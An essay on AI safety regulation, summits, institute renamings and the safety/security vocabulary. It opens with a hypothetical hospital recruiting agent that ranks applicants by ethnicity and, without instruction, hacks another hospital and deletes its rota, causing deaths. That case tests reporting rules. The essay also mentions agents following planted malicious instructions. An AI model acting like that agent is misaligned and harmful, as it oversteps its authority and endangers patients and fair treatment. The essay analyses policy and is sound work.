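Suppose that in March 2027 a developer with $2 billion in yearly revenue sells a model in California, New York and the European Union. The model was trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations. A Belgian hospital uses it as an agent to recruit nurses. The agent ranks applicants from one ethnic group below equally qualified applicants from others. Without being told to, it also breaks into a second hospital's computers and deletes the staff rota so that more nurses will be free. Two patients die in the confusion, and the repairs cost $40 million.

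In California this would not count as a catastrophe, because two deaths and $40 million are far below the thresholds. But developers must also report any "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury", with no minimum number of victims. The statute does not define loss of control. The developer might argue that control was never lost because the hospital could have switched the agent off at any time, and the state might reply that nobody knew there was a reason to. If the state is right, the developer has 15 days to report the deaths. The same question would probably arise in New York, where the deadline is 72 hours.

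A developer that had signed the European code would have fewer grounds for argument. Under the code, it must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days and a death within ten, if it has reason to suspect that its model was involved. If the disruption to the hospital was irreversible, the limit could be two days. The developer might also have to report the ranking of applicants separately, within 15 days, because the code also covers breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. Neither American law covers the ranking. Other laws forbid discrimination in hiring, but officials would not treat it as a frontier AI safety issue.

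The thresholds in a framework like OpenAI's concern a model's abilities, not who was harmed, so the break-in would be evidence that the model had reached a higher level of cyber ability than the developer thought. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* would class the break-in as a malfunction, or as malicious use if a criminal had ordered it.

Suppose instead that a criminal ordered the attack and directed every step, and that 60 patients died. California's clause on cyberattacks applies only when a model acts with no meaningful human oversight. Read literally, the law would not treat this worse event as a catastrophe unless it fit under another heading. The European code would still require a report, because it counts deaths regardless of who gave the instructions.

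The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face was the year's most discussed safety failure, but it does not clearly count as a "critical safety incident" for a frontier developer under SB 53. If nobody was hurt, it could probably qualify only if a model deceived its developer in a way that demonstrated a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

### The summits and Vance's speech

The British government held the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, where 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration with the European Union. Later hosts left "safety" out of the title. South Korea held the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, France the AI Action Summit in February 2025 and India the AI Impact Summit in February 2026. The Seoul summit still addressed safety. METR records that 16 companies promised there to publish frontier safety frameworks, and that four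 more joined them later. An update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) found that at least 12 had published or announced one, but it also cited a study in which companies had kept earlier voluntary commitments unevenly.

In his Paris speech of 11 February 2025, J.D. Vance said that not all concerns about AI safety should "go out the window", a remark that reports of the speech often omitted. But he suspected large companies of asking for safety rules that would protect them from competitors, and he said that hand-wringing about safety would not win the future. He also promised that American AI would be free of ideological bias and would not become a tool of censorship, and he mocked image generators that had portrayed George Washington as black.

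That example came from early 2024, when Google's Gemini produced pictures showing historical figures as the wrong race, apparently because its developers had tried to stop it from showing mostly white people. Albergotti had feared that quarrels over such pictures would also discredit safety work on biological weapons.

In July 2025 President Trump signed an order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It told agencies to buy only language models that were truthful and ideologically neutral. Supporters see the order as removing a political slant that developers had added. But it is also a government rule about what a model may output, so the dispute is partly over which restrictions count as "censorship".

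### The renamed institutes

Britain launched its AI Safety Institute at the time of the Bletchley summit. The founding plan included tests of dangerous capabilities, societal impacts, the security of AI systems and loss of control. On 14 February 2025, three days after Vance's speech, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute. He wanted it to concentrate on serious risks with security implications, and he announced a joint team with the Home Office to study crimes such as fraud and making child sexual abuse images. According to the announcement, the institute would not focus on bias or free speech, but Kyle also said its work would not change.

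Both statements could be true if the institute had done little on bias. Its first published results, from May 2024, covered AI models' knowledge of chemistry and biology, their hacking skills, their ability to act as agents, and how easily users could get round their safeguards. But Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute was alarmed that ministers had explicitly removed bias from the institute's scope. Published results cannot show what staff had planned to do next, and an explicit exclusion makes it hard for anyone there to start work on bias.

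The institute's later work fits its new name only loosely. In July 2025 it launched a £15 million fund for alignment research, which is largely about systems that misbehave without an attacker. It has also studied political persuasion by chatbots and people's emotional reliance on them. Many writers separate security from safety by whether someone intends harm, and by that test much of this work is safety. The timing of the name change suggests that the British government wanted to please the new American administration, but this is weak evidence, because officials seldom plan a new name and a new police-related team in three days.

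The American institute changed more. The Biden administration announced it in November 2023 and placed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology, part of the Commerce Department. The institute's 2024 plan included risks to national security, public safety and individual rights. In March 2025 *Wired* reported that the agency had dropped references to AI safety, responsible AI and fairness from its instructions to outside partners, and had asked them to reduce "ideological bias". On 3 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He complained that people had used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security", although the change made national security more central to the institute.

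The center kept its voluntary agreements with companies and its tests for cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. Its stated purpose no longer included individual rights. Its new tasks were to assess foreign AI systems and oppose foreign regulations that burden American companies. In September 2025 it published a comparison of American models with those of DeepSeek, a Chinese company. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as those using leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their work. The center also measured how often the Chinese models repeated the Chinese Communist Party's claims. The test of malicious instructions would have suited the old institute well, but it is hard to imagine the institute giving such prominence to a test of political content.

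Ten members founded the institutes' international network in San Francisco in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In December 2025 they also dropped "safety" from its name, calling it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. The new name describes their joint work, which had mostly been figuring out how to run the same test in different countries and languages and get comparable results. The change also means that the American center no longer belongs to a body with a name its own government had abandoned.

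Japan and Canada still had AI safety institutes after Britain and the United States dropped "safety" from the names of theirs, and Australia announced a new AI safety institute in November 2025. The Australian institute and the American center, which promotes innovation, might run the same cyber test.

### One word for safety and security

Britain's renaming of its AI Safety Institute as the AI Security Institute is hard to express in Chinese, because the word *anquan* covers both safety and security, as in *shipin anquan* (food safety) and *guojia anquan* (national security). A translator who used the ordinary word would give the institute the same name before and after the change. Chinese speakers can add other words to make the distinction, but they do not have to make it every time they mention the subject.

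English translators of Chinese rules have to choose whether to translate *anquan* as "safety" or "security". In February 2024 a Chinese standards committee issued *anquan* requirements for generative AI services, and English versions of the title have used both words. The document lists 31 risks in five groups. They include content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination, unfair commercial practices, breaches of other people's rights, and answers too unreliable for uses such as medicine. An American who reads "AI safety requirements" may expect tests for dangerous capabilities and instead find political censorship. In September 2024 the same committee released a framework whose official English title is "AI Safety Governance Framework". It covers data theft, biased results and the possibility that AI might one day escape human control.

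Vance's link between safety and censorship therefore describes some Chinese rules better than most American frontier frameworks. But having a single word for safety and security does not explain the censorship, because German also has one, *Sicherheit*, and German law protects political speech. The German Aerospace Center, for example, calls its *Institut für KI-Sicherheit* the Institute for AI Safety and Security in English.

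Engineers in different industries use the French words *sécurité* and *sûreté* in opposite ways. In nuclear power, *sûreté* means preventing accidents and *sécurité* includes protection from attack. In aviation, the meanings are roughly reversed. France's national body for testing AI has *sécurité* in its name, which English translations can defensibly render as either "safety" or "security". Japan avoided this problem by writing the English word "safety" phonetically in its institute's name. Japanese readers can tell that the name refers to the international discussion of AI safety, but they may not know which meaning of "safety" the founders intended.
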